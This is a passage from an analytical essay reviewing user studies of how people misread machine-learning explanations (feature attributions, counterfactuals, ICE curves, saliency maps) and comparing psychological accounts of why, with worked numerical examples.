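| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues give the 39% as a number but only plot the other three values in that column. The figures here for those three are estimates calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. The same calculation reproduces the accuracies for explicated information, so the estimates should be close.

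Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the four explanations, participants did worse than this on information the explanation didn't specify, so they weren't simply guessing, but thought they could infer something from the explanation. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

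### Do the easiest explanations mislead most?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. The two types that participants understood best, the decision surface and feature importance, do have the lowest scores for unspecified information. But four types are limited evidence for a general rule, and one of them fits it badly.

The results for model architecture do not fit the rule that easier explanations mislead people more. Model architecture explanations were the hardest type by both measures, with the lowest accuracy on explicated information and by far the lowest rating for ease of understanding, so under that rule they should mislead least. But participants recognized their limits significantly less often than those of the counterfactual, and the regression found no significant difference between model architecture and the two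 easiest types. Most of the evidence for the rule therefore comes from the counterfactual doing better than every other type, even though participants rated it only 0.4 points harder than feature importance on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1.8 points for model architecture.

The statements also differed between explanation types. For feature importance, participants had to resist the claim that a higher BMI and age would increase the predicted risk. Many people already believe this about disease in general, so they could have answered "true" without using the chart. Comparing the decision surface with the counterfactual is fairer because, in the decision-tree version, both came with the statement that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven factors for this patient. More people resisted this statement after reading the counterfactual than after seeing the decision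 surface. This fits the rule, although a coloured plot and a sentence differ in more than ease.

The data do not show that the individuals who understand an explanation best also read the most into it. Participants who did well on information the explanation specified did about as badly as everyone else on information it left unspecified. Of six personal characteristics, only education was significantly associated with recognizing what the explanations left open.

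It is safer to conclude that understanding what an explanation conveys does little to stop people from reading too much into it. An explanation that is easy to understand may therefore do more harm, since people are more willing to rely on it, but no one in the study was asked to act on an explanation.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 72 for explicated information and 67 for unspecified information, a small drop given how much worse the answers were. People with the right answer were more confident than people with the wrong one for explicated information, but less confident for unspecified information. The latter difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture. This is partly expected, because a person who is unsure may well choose "cannot infer". But the least confident participants chose that answer only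 slightly more often than average (1.95 times compared with 1.88), so uncertainty does not seem to explain much of the pattern.

### The assumptions people supply

The survey shows how often people drew conclusions that an explanation did not support, but not how they reasoned. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes. Participants considered an applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network that used six features. They saw, one at a time, three explanations of this score: SHAP contributions, a counterfactual and ICE curves. After each one, they answered the same four questions using only that explanation and described how they had reached their answers.

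No explanation supports answers to all four questions. In the table below, "yes" means that the explanation supports an answer. Where it does not, the table gives the number of participants, out of nine, who drew an answer from it anyway.

| Question | SHAP contributions | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | yes | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of a feature help or hurt? | yes | 4 | 6 |
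| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | yes | yes |

Participants generally read the displays correctly where the table has a "yes". Elsewhere, they usually made an assumption about how the explanation worked instead of concluding that the information was missing.

Four people assumed that a negative SHAP contribution meant the feature's value was too low. One of them said that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex needed to increase them. The applicant with seven credit accounts would lose 5 points by following this reasoning.

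When reading the counterfactual, seven people assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important. But for the applicant with five accounts, the number of accounts makes its largest positive contribution, and no counterfactual for a higher score would mention it because it is already at its best value. Four people also inferred how a feature had affected the score from whether the counterfactual raised or lowered it. One reasoned that a feature which needs to increase must have contributed negatively. But an applicant with four accounts needs a fifth to reach a score of 10, even though the contribution at four accounts is +1.

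With the ICE curves, all nine participants ranked the features by the slope or shape of their curves and assumed that the trends for Alex would hold for other applicants. Trends for one input may not hold for another. In the first invented review model from earlier, adding "good" raises the output for an empty review but lowers it for the review "not", so a curve that is accurate for one of these reviews has the wrong direction for the other.

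ICE curves can show what one change would do, but not what several changes would do together. Participants combined the effects of several curves to work out how Alex could reach 50, a question the researchers count as within scope. This works only if the features do not interact, which seems doubtful. Features do interact in the review model, where deleting "not" from "not good" raises the output by 0.80 and deleting "good" raises it by 0.30. Adding both effects to the starting output of 0.10 gives 1.20, which is off the scale. The actual output with both words deleted is 0.50.

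Nine interviews can show how people reason, but they are too few to measure how common each mistake is. Being asked four questions in a row may also have led people to assume that each had an answer. This is unlikely to be the only reason they drew unsupported conclusions, since participants in the earlier survey seldom chose "cannot infer" even though it was an option, and a later online trial with 316 people found the same weakness.

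### Why more information did not correct them

In the next stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard. The dashboard had all the information needed to answer the four questions. Anyone who had erred only because they lacked information should therefore have corrected themselves, but participants did not do so reliably.

Participants often settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for every question, treating the others as further evidence on the same point. One person ranked the features from the ICE curves and then found that the SHAP contributions seemed to agree. The ranking should have come from the contributions, but the participant took the agreement as proof that the curves could also show it. When explanations seemed to conflict, people sometimes dropped the one they understood less. Another participant could not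 make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP display and relied on the curves alone.

Some of this reasoning is better than it looks. One participant argued that Alex's number of loans had helped the score because it was at the peak of its curve and the counterfactual did not involve more loans. If a model's features do not interact, being at the peak is enough to show this, because the highest point of a curve cannot lie below the curve's average. The argument can fail for a neural network, which allows interactions, but the participant could not have learned this from the dashboard. Someone who uses a shortcut that is often right will often find that the other explanations agree with it, and so has little reason to give it up.

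In the last stage, participants asked a conversational system their own questions, and it replied to each with a suitable explanation. The misreadings often persisted. One participant saw a ranking of the features for the whole model, noticed that it differed from the ranking for Alex, and was confused. Another read about the SHAP contributions but still preferred to get the ranking from the ICE curves, because these also showed what would happen if the values changed. The system gave participants the right explanation but did not tell them why the earlier one could not answer their question.

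Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call explanations that lead to this kind of mistake "leaky explanations". They borrow the idea from software, where a leaky abstraction is supposed to hide complicated details but can't be used correctly in some situations without knowing them. An explanation leaks when the reader's question depends on something the explanation leaves out. The contribution of −2 leaves out the shape of the curve, which doesn't matter if an applicant only wants to know how the number of accounts affected the score compared with the average. But an applicant who wants advice needs to know the shape, and may assume without realizing it that more accounts are better.

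Whether an explanation leaks therefore depends on the reader's question. An ICE curve is enough to show which way to change a feature, but it leaks if the reader wants to know which feature mattered most. This makes the term more specific than "limited scope", which applies to every explanation and often does no harm. The idea fits the interviews well, partly because it came from them, but it does not predict which assumption a particular reader will make.

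### From a few cases to the whole model

All nine interview participants expected Alex's curves to apply to other people. Readers may generalize from contributions in the same way. If they see applicants with three, four and five accounts, whose contributions are −2, +1 and +2, they may conclude that having more accounts raises the model's output. This rule fits every case they have seen but fails for everyone with more than five accounts. The contributions are local explanations, which each concern one prediction, so they don't support a rule about the whole model.

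In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this step with 40 participants they observed directly and 107 unsupervised crowdworkers. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Each value in the table was shaded according to its Shapley value, which made the table a kind of saliency explanation. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

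Chromik and colleagues expected participants to show an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. In the original experiments on this illusion, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding of devices such as crossbows after they had to explain how the devices work. The researchers expected the shaded table to raise participants' sense that they understood the model, and a test of that understanding to lower it again.

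The ratings fell after the test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that such ratings consistently fall when people have to apply what they think they have understood.

Participants had reason to be less confident, because their 16 requests covered at most 4% of the possible applicants. Five of the model's features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, which allows 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 different applicants. If every feature had a fixed effect, 16 requests could be enough, because a reader would have only 11 numbers to work out. But a random forest lets the effect of one feature depend on the others, and the shading does not show where this happens. A participant who knew which features the model used, and what those features did in 16 cases, could easily feel that they knew how the model worked.

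A fall in self-rated understanding does not show that the first rating was too high, because a hard test can make people doubt things they do understand. The same survey of user studies mentions research in which showing people how a model works improved their measured understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood it. Self-ratings can evidently be wrong in either direction, so they are poor evidence of what people have learned from an explanation.

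*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) instead measured how well participants could estimate a dollar value that an AI system would output. Local explanations, which explain single predictions, helped participants while they were on the screen. The benefit did not last for new cases without an explanation, because participants had not learned to infer what the factors would be. For cases classed as special in the study, people who had trained on explanations covering groups of cases made estimates with 17.7% less error than people who had trained on local explanations. This suggests that even careful readers may be unable to build a good picture of the whole model from local explanations, so overconfidence isn't the only problem.

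### Misreadings by data scientists

Even people who build models may not know what these displays leave out. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted such problems in a census dataset, trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and watched 11 other data scientists explore the results. Six of the 11 used a generalized additive model, whose output is a sum of separate curves that people can inspect directly. The other five used SHAP with a model based on decision trees. All 11 had a printed tutorial for their tool.

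| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The data date from 1994 and may no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| The model's errors have to suggest improvements, from 20 examples | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced by the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same information on education in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for hours worked per week | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

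A correct display can lead to a false conclusion. In one study, researchers changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners in the data, which made the predicted income jump at that age. A plot of this jump is faithful to the model, but a data scientist can't conclude from it that 38-year-olds really do earn more, because an explanation of a model's output can't show whether the data behind the model are sound.

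Education appeared as two features, one categorical and one numeric. When two features carry the same information, a model can divide its reliance between them, and each then looks less important than education is. Suppose education contributes 4 units in total, split evenly between its two features, and age contributes 3. The chart shows 2 for each education feature and 3 for age. A reader can read every bar correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model relies more on age than on education.

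These counts need some caution because a participant who missed a planted problem may have overlooked it without believing anything false. The study also had no group working without a tool, so it cannot show whether the tools helped or hurt. Kaur and colleagues found more direct evidence in a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the visualizations showed. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed suspicious things about it. They did so even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, although more experienced participants did so less often.

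Data scientists therefore made two different mistakes: some could not say what the display meant, and some trusted it to reveal problems outside its scope. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi report that Collaris and colleagues also found that data scientists' expectations of local feature importance could conflict with the methods' assumptions. Chromik and colleagues mention an evaluation by Collaris and colleagues in which users did not question whether local explanations were valid, even when the researchers provoked them to.

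### The unstated comparison in an image map

A contribution of −2 means little to someone who doesn't know that it is relative to an average of 8. Heatmaps over photographs raise a similar problem, since they rarely show which alternative the model's answer is being compared with. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a model has labelled "husky". A viewer might want to know which parts of the photograph support that label ("why husky?"), or which parts favour husky over another breed ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Elisha and colleagues call a map that answers the first question pointwise and a map that answers the second contrastive.

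The two maps can look quite different. Suppose an invented classifier adds up evidence from three parts of the photograph.

| Part of the photograph | Husky | Shih-tzu | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leash | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Fur | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Blue eyes | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 3 |

A pointwise map for "husky" would mark the leash most strongly, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the leash made the model choose "husky" over "shih-tzu". The leash adds 4 to the scores of both breeds, so it does not favor either. Subtracting the shih-tzu column from the husky column gives 0 for the leash, 3 for the fur and 2 for the eyes, so a contrastive map would mark the fur most strongly. If the alternative is the cat, the leash accounts for the entire difference.

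A saliency map might also explain a label at different levels of detail, either why the model labels the image a husky in particular or why it labels it a dog at all. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A viewer who does not know which label the map explains can't tell whether marked fur is evidence for the breed or for the species.

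Two saliency maps labeled "husky" can explain different quantities, depending on whether the software explains the class's total or its probability. Classifiers usually convert their totals into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "husky" also depends on the totals of all the other classes. If "husky" and "shih-tzu" were the only options, removing the leash would lower both totals by 4, and the probability of "husky" would stay at about 99.3%. A Shapley map of the total would mark the leash most strongly, while a Shapley map of the probability would leave it blank, and both maps would be faithful.

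Most methods for making these maps address the pointwise question about a single class. According to Elisha and colleagues, so do most tests of faithfulness, including erasure tests, because they follow the score of only one class. A map can therefore pass such a test and still not answer the question of a viewer who has an alternative class in mind. Elisha and colleagues propose further tests for the other questions and apply their tests to ten saliency methods, four model architectures and three datasets. One test blanks out the most strongly marked pixels in steps of 10% and tracks the gap between the probabilities of two classes. These tests measure how well a map answers a given question about the model, but not how often viewers think it answers a different one.

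## Why readers fill in what is missing

In the interviews about Alex's credit score, people often filled gaps in the explanations with assumptions. Different researchers have suggested that such assumptions may come from readers' ideas about why people highlight things, the explanation they would have given themselves, earlier cases, or their knowledge of the subject. Each source leads to different mistakes, so it helps to know which one readers are relying on before trying to prevent them.

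### Who marked the text, and for what purpose

Someone who finds an underlined sentence in a library book can usually guess why a previous reader underlined it. Schuff and colleagues mention research on why people mark text, such as to summarize it, memorize a passage they might forget, or note a contradiction. A heatmap looks much like a marked-up page, so readers may see a purpose in it too, although nobody highlighted the words for a purpose.

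*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people explain behaviour by identifying the steps that led to a decision (causal attribution) and, at the same time, attributing intentions to those steps (social attribution). Faithfulness concerns only the causal steps, so a reader can see a faithful heatmap and still ascribe the wrong purpose to it.

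The main example is a type of text classifier with two components. The selector picks some of the words, and the predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the selected words, or highlights, faithful because the predictor receives no other words. A reader could take the highlights as a summary, chosen before any decision was made and containing everything the decision needed. Or the reader could take them as evidence, chosen to support a decision the model had already made from the whole text. Only the first interpretation would justify concluding that the other words played no part in the decision.

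Readers can't rely on either reading with these models. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who was disappointed that a film about the history of Iran was so short. The selector may have learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It could classify the review as negative for that reason and pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. The highlight would then correctly show what the predictor received but leave out the word that determined the answer.

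The selector could even put the answer in the pattern of the highlighting, for example by marking words near the start of negative reviews and near the end of positive ones. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether this was possible, they trained a network to guess a classifier's output from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a set of film reviews with two labels, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern. The pattern could also have come from the reviews themselves, for example if negative reviewers tend to give their verdict in a different part of the review than positive reviewers do.

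Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to be faithful in a way that matches the purpose readers see in them. They propose that the model first classify the full text and that the selector then find words for which the predictor gives the same answer, so that the highlight is evidence for that answer. In the first "not good" model, the word "not" would pass this check, because the output for "not" alone is 0.40, still negative. But a reader who took the highlight as a summary would miss the effect of "good".

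*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes a related danger, that social attribution can make an interpretation more plausible without making it more faithful. Readers may stop asking questions once they find a purpose that fits neatly. It is an open question how often readers take an explanation as a summary and how often as evidence, because the two readings come from argument and from research on how people explain things to each other.

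### The parts of the story that a heatmap omits

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, extend this idea to other kinds of explanation. They draw on psychological research into folk concepts of behaviour, the everyday categories people use to explain why someone did something. They illustrate these categories with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed an unseen bump threw the car off the road.

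The sign and the debris are representation causes, because they affected how the software represented the world. The internal representation is that the limit was 50 km/h. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the accident without affecting what the software represented. People understand each of these by comparing it with a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

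A heatmap over text gives only the representation causes. Suppose it marks "Mexican" in the positive restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", an example adapted from Jacovi and colleagues. The reader learns that the word mattered, but not which meaning the model used or which replacement would change the output. One reader may think of the word as a country and expect the output to change if it were replaced with "Indian". Another may think of it as a type of food and expect the output to change with "fish". An auditor who sees "she" marked in a job application may assume that the model uses it as a sign of gender, when the model might use it only to work out which person the sentence is about.

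This account assumes that people see the model as an actor with something like a mind, and beginners don't seem to be the only ones who do. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which both students of AI and people without that background attributed human-like thinking to an AI system after reading its explanations.

The account works well for locating the gaps a reader is likely to fill, but it is less helpful for predicting what the reader will fill them with, since "country" and "type of food" fit it equally well. Its test of success is also a problem because the result depends on which observations the reader makes. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the reader's picture of the model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the model do not contradict it. In the "not good" example, a reader who checked only whether the output was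 positive or negative would find no contradiction.

### Comparing the map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) gives a more precise theory of how people use a photograph and a saliency map to guess which of two labels an AI gave the photograph. According to the theory, people expect the AI to see what they see, so they start from their own view of the photograph. They then compare the AI's map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each label. The more the AI's map resembles their own map for a label, the more likely they think it is that the AI chose that label.

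Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, where x is the photograph, e is the map and c is a label:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ over both labels c′ of p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is the prior, the probability the person gives to the label before seeing the map. The likelihood p(e | c, x) is how probable it is that the person would have given this map as the explanation for the label:

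p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]

Here s is the similarity between the AI's map and the person's own map for that label. It is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two maps' values, divided by the product of the square roots of each map's sum of squares. It is 1 when the maps have the same pattern and 0 when they have no marked pixel in common. The theory's only free parameter is λ, which sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar.

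The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed that people generalize less from one thing to another as the two become less similar. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports this with 605,019 human judgements about natural images. Applying the law to explanations of images goes beyond this evidence.

One image in the experiment showed a toaster that the AI had classified as a quill. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the photograph is divided into three regions and the toaster has a thin, curved cord that looks a bit like a feather.

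| Region | Reader's map for "toaster" | Reader's map for "quill" | AI's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cord | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The AI's map has a similarity of 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 with the reader's map for "toaster" and 0.80 with the map for "quill". If λ is 5, the likelihoods are about 0.28 and 1.84. Suppose that the reader was 80% sure of "toaster" before seeing the map. The probability of "quill" is now

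(1.84 × 0.2) / (1.84 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.8) ≈ 62%

The reader has changed their mind, even though the AI's map marks the body of the toaster quite strongly.

With two labels, the formula multiplies the prior odds by exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)], so only the difference between the two similarities matters. A map that marks only the table under the toaster has a similarity of 0 with both of the reader's maps, so it leaves the reader at 20% for "quill". Readers who would draw the same map for both labels, such as someone who would mark the whole dog to justify either "husky" or "shih-tzu", could learn nothing about the AI's choice from any saliency map.

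### How well the theory predicts people's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. One group of 41 people predicted the AI's label from the photograph alone, and their average answers served as the prior. Another 46 people saw the saliency map as well. Of the other participants, 65 outlined the parts of each photograph that mattered for the correct label, and 72 did the same for the alternative label. The researchers averaged these outlines to get the maps that people would expect.

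Without a saliency map, people predicted that the AI would choose the correct label in 73% of trials, far more often than it did. When the AI had made a mistake, the maps brought people's predictions 14 percentage points closer to the AI's labels. When the AI was right, the maps made predictions slightly worse, perhaps because some of them marked odd parts of the photograph. Of the 89 maps, 33 made people's predictions less accurate. The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about whether the AI was right, and its predictions for individual photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers.

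This correlation probably makes the theory look better than it is. The theory starts from the answers that other people gave for the same photographs, and those answers alone may correlate well with the answers people gave after seeing the maps. A better measure is how much the theory improves on a baseline that uses only those starting answers. Seeing the map changed the accuracy of people's predictions by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies that the baseline has a mean squared error of about 0.035. The theory's error was 0.014 lower, or roughly 40%. Some of the remaining error must be noise, because only about 40 people answered for each photograph in each group.

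Yang and colleagues also tried a version that compares maps by adding up the differences between their pixels. It did only 0.005 worse than the full theory, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the AI's map with a human one at all, and less from the particular measure of similarity.

The claim that people project their own views onto the AI has weaker support. A person who can see a toaster will predict "toaster" whether they assume that the AI thinks like them or only that it is accurate, so the 73% fits both assumptions.

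### Learning from earlier cases

People who regularly use an AI system see many of its predictions and may learn from these rather than rely on their own view. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a model of such people. They first asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting which of two labels an AI would give to a row of data with five features.

Some students saw signed attributions, which show how strongly each feature pushed the AI towards one label or the other. Others saw importance scores, which show how strongly a feature supported the AI's label but not which label that was. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies in the students' comments. They then ran an online study with 335 people and worked out which strategy best fitted each person's answers. The last column gives the range across three datasets for people who saw importance scores.

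| Strategy | What the person does | Share with importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Learns which few features tend to separate the labels, and ignores the explanation | 22–35% |
| Salient features | Takes the features marked as most important in this case and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Attribution sum | Decides which label each feature supports and adds up the scores | 37–39% |
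| Importance categorization | Looks for similar patterns of importance scores and ignores the features' values | 3–7% |

Three of the strategies depend on recalling similar cases. In CoAX, the weight of a remembered case falls exponentially with its distance from the new one. The researchers fixed the rate of forgetting so that the weight is also proportional to 1/√t, where t is the time since the person saw the case, so a case four times as old counts half as much. The model's probability that the person will choose a label is that label's share of the total weight. If a person recalls two cases of Label 2 with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and one case of Label 1 with a weight of 0.2, the probability of answering "Label 2" is 1.4/1.6, or about 88%.

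The attribution sum shows how people fill in a missing direction. With importance scores, CoAX uses stored cases with similar values to determine which label each feature supports (y = +1 or −1). It multiplies each score a by this sign, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function σ. The formula is P = σ(ζ Σ a·y), where ζ sets how strongly the total affects this probability.

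Suppose a wine has importance scores of 0.6 for alcohol, 0.3 for sulphates and 0.2 for acidity, and ζ is 5. Someone who remembers alcohol as a sign of Label 2 and the other two as signs of Label 1 gets a total of 0.1, and answers "Label 2" with a probability of 62%. But the display leaves out features that counted against the AI's label, so all three scores must support the same label. Someone who realized this and was right about alcohol would get 1.1, and answer "Label 2" with a probability above 99%. The students' comments suggest that at least some people weigh the scores against each other instead.

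Signed attributions show the direction, so people do not have to fill it in. Everyone's answers fitted a strategy of summing the attributions, except for people who seemed to be answering at random. This result may be partly predetermined, since the first study had found only that strategy for this type of explanation. When the attributions were no longer on the screen, only 32–65% of people still fitted the strategy. The rest went back to looking at a few features that seemed to matter in general.

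### CoAX and its rivals

The three datasets were about wine quality, types of forest cover and personal income. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared how well CoAX and three standard machine-learning methods (a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network) imitated each person. They used two measures, both of which are better when lower. The negative log-likelihood is lower when the model gives the person's answers a higher probability. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises each parameter, because a model with more parameters can fit noise more easily.

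| Explanation | Log-likelihood: CoAX | Log-likelihood: best rival | BIC: CoAX | BIC: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed attributions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

With importance scores, a value of 0.38 means that CoAX typically gave about a 68% probability to the answer the person chose, compared with 55% for the best alternative and 50% for a coin toss. This is a real improvement, but still far from predicting what a particular person will say.

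By the BIC, CoAX is only slightly ahead in the first two rows. In the third it does worse than both the neural network (21.3) and nearest neighbours (22.3), although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best fit. The reason is the BIC's penalty of about 2.9 points per parameter for a session of 18 answers. The published values are consistent with about five parameters for CoAX and two for each rival. It seems reasonable to take the penalty seriously, because the researchers fitted CoAX to each person's answers and then chose the best-fitting strategy. They trained the rivals on the AI's labels for ten training cases and used the person's answers only to tune the rivals' settings.

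The paper also reports a correlation of 0.988 between the average accuracy of people and of simulated participants. But the simulated participants used the mix of strategies and the parameter values that the researchers had found in the human data, so the correlation isn't an independent test.

### What the reader already knows

The CoAX study used anonymous labels and topics that the researchers thought most people know little about. This makes it easier to see how people learn from cases, but it prevents them from using much of the knowledge that readers normally bring to an explanation.

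Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that this knowledge is essential for some purposes. They distinguish between understanding what the model will output, what the correct answer is, and whether the model has made a mistake. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help people understand what it will output. But once a person has seen the model's prediction, such an explanation cannot improve their understanding of the correct answer or of the model's mistakes unless they have intuitions about the task.

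Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation contains no information about the correct answer beyond what the input and the model already contain, because it is calculated from them. They also assume that the prediction is the best use the model can make of its information. In their example, an alien who cannot read human languages receives an article that a model has classified as sport, with "basketball" highlighted. The alien can learn that this string of characters leads the model to predict "sport", but not whether the article really is about sport.

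A human reader can fill in what an explanation leaves out, because the meaning of a highlighted word links the explanation to the subject. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that might help a reader notice that the model has gone wrong. One is about relevance, for example that race should not affect a prediction of reoffending. The other is about mechanism, for example that more education should make reoffending less likely. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar point about checking an AI's advice, with the example that a person can check a proposed route through a maze only if they know what counts as a valid path.

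The theorem may be slightly too strong, because it does not seem to allow for intuitions about models in general. If an explanation's scores add up to the model's output, a reader can work out that one prediction scored 0.51 and another 0.99. A reader who knows that models make more mistakes near the threshold can then trust the second prediction more, without knowing anything about the subject.

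Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from their age and level of education. Participants saw an invented model's prediction and were told which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. They agreed with the prediction 54% of the time, while another group that saw the same features labeled "A" and "B" agreed 71% of the time. The researchers call the second group's agreement over-reliance, but this seems questionable, because by their own argument someone with no intuitions about a task does best to follow the model.

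Seventy of the participants believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 91% of predictions when the explanation fitted these beliefs, and with 84% of the same predictions when the explanation contradicted both. They agreed with only 22–25% of predictions that went against their own expectations, so they seem to have paid much more attention to the prediction than to the explanation.

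### Belief bias

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studies how prior beliefs affect tests of explanations. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by how believable it is instead of how well it follows from the evidence. People are more likely to reject a valid argument that concludes no birds can fly than one with the same form that concludes no cats can fly.

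The researchers asked people to predict which words a model would pick from a passage to answer a question. One model was fairly accurate. Another followed the strange rule of always picking the first appearance of the question's last word. Participants saw either no explanation or the ten words that one of two attribution methods scored highest. They learned the model's answer after every prediction, and the researchers excluded each person's first 15 predictions from the analysis.

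| Measure | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model: participant named the model's answer | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Strange rule: participant named the model's answer | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Strange rule: participant named the correct answer | 48% | 22% | 6% |

Integrated gradients did better for the accurate model and plain gradients for the strange one, so researchers who tested only accurate models could recommend the wrong method. In a second experiment, participants chose the better of two models from their explanations. Both methods worked well when one model followed the strange rule. When both models were reasonable but one was clearly better, participants chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing.

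González and colleagues attribute these results to belief bias, which fits the people who saw no explanation well. They kept giving the correct answer about half the time, even after repeated feedback that the model did something else. But the explanations had a large effect on the others. People shown plain gradients named the correct answer only 6% of the time, so most of them had evidently stopped assuming the model would be right.

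The results for the accurate model may also have another cause. With integrated gradients, the share of people who named the correct answer rose from 46% to 88%. The highlighting may have helped them find the answer in the passage, in which case their predictions are weak evidence of whether they understood the model.

### Where the accounts disagree

Some of these accounts are compatible because they concern different beliefs. Yang and colleagues and CoAX both model what people think the output will be. Jacovi and colleagues study how people think the model reached the output, and Chen and colleagues study whether people can tell that the output is wrong. The same person can ascribe a purpose to a heatmap, use remembered cases to predict the output, and use their own knowledge to decide whether to accept it.

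These accounts conflict over explanations that look strange to the reader. Suppose the model's heatmap for a film review marks only the full stop. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the heatmap should not affect which output the reader predicts, because a full stop resembles neither the reader's explanation for "positive" nor the one for "negative". According to CoAX, the reader should recall earlier reviews and predict whatever label went with them. The social accounts suggest that the reader will find some reason for the highlighting, such as that a full stop signals a blunt writer. If the reader can see the model's prediction, Chen and colleagues' account suggests that they will trust that prediction less.

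Each account has trouble explaining some of the evidence. The Bayesian theory has no term for experience, so a reader's thousandth saliency map should affect them the same way as the first. But González and colleagues found that participants who were given explanations became more accurate after about 15 examples. The theory also covers only a choice between labels, so it is hard to apply to an applicant who wonders what to change.

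CoAX contains nothing about what features mean, so it can't explain why readers rate emotional words as more important than neutral words of the same colour, or why people in the income experiment agreed less with explanations that contradicted their beliefs.

The social accounts do not easily explain why, in some conditions, a quarter or more of people answer as if the explanation were not there, since people who fill gaps in an explanation are still using it. The account based on intuitions identifies what a reader needs to detect a mistake, but not which conclusion a reader with the wrong intuition will reach.

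None of them was designed to explain the effect of word length. The Bayesian theory might account for the effect, because the theory compares maps pixel by pixel and a longer word covers more pixels. This would also fit the finding that the effect disappears when bars replace the colours. However, the theory predicts labels, not importance ratings, so this is only a guess.

### An experiment that could separate them

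A useful experiment would give people an explanation they would never have given themselves and control what they had seen beforehand. Participants could use a few facts about a person, including the number of letters in their surname, to predict whether a model labels that person's income high or low. Before seeing any of the model's predictions, they would mark which facts they would cite to justify each label. Presumably almost nobody would cite the surname's length.

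The participants would then see training cases with importance scores and the model's answers. For half of the participants, surname length would have a high score whenever the model predicted a high income, and for the other half, whenever it predicted a low income. The test would be a new case in which only surname length has a high score and the prediction is hidden.

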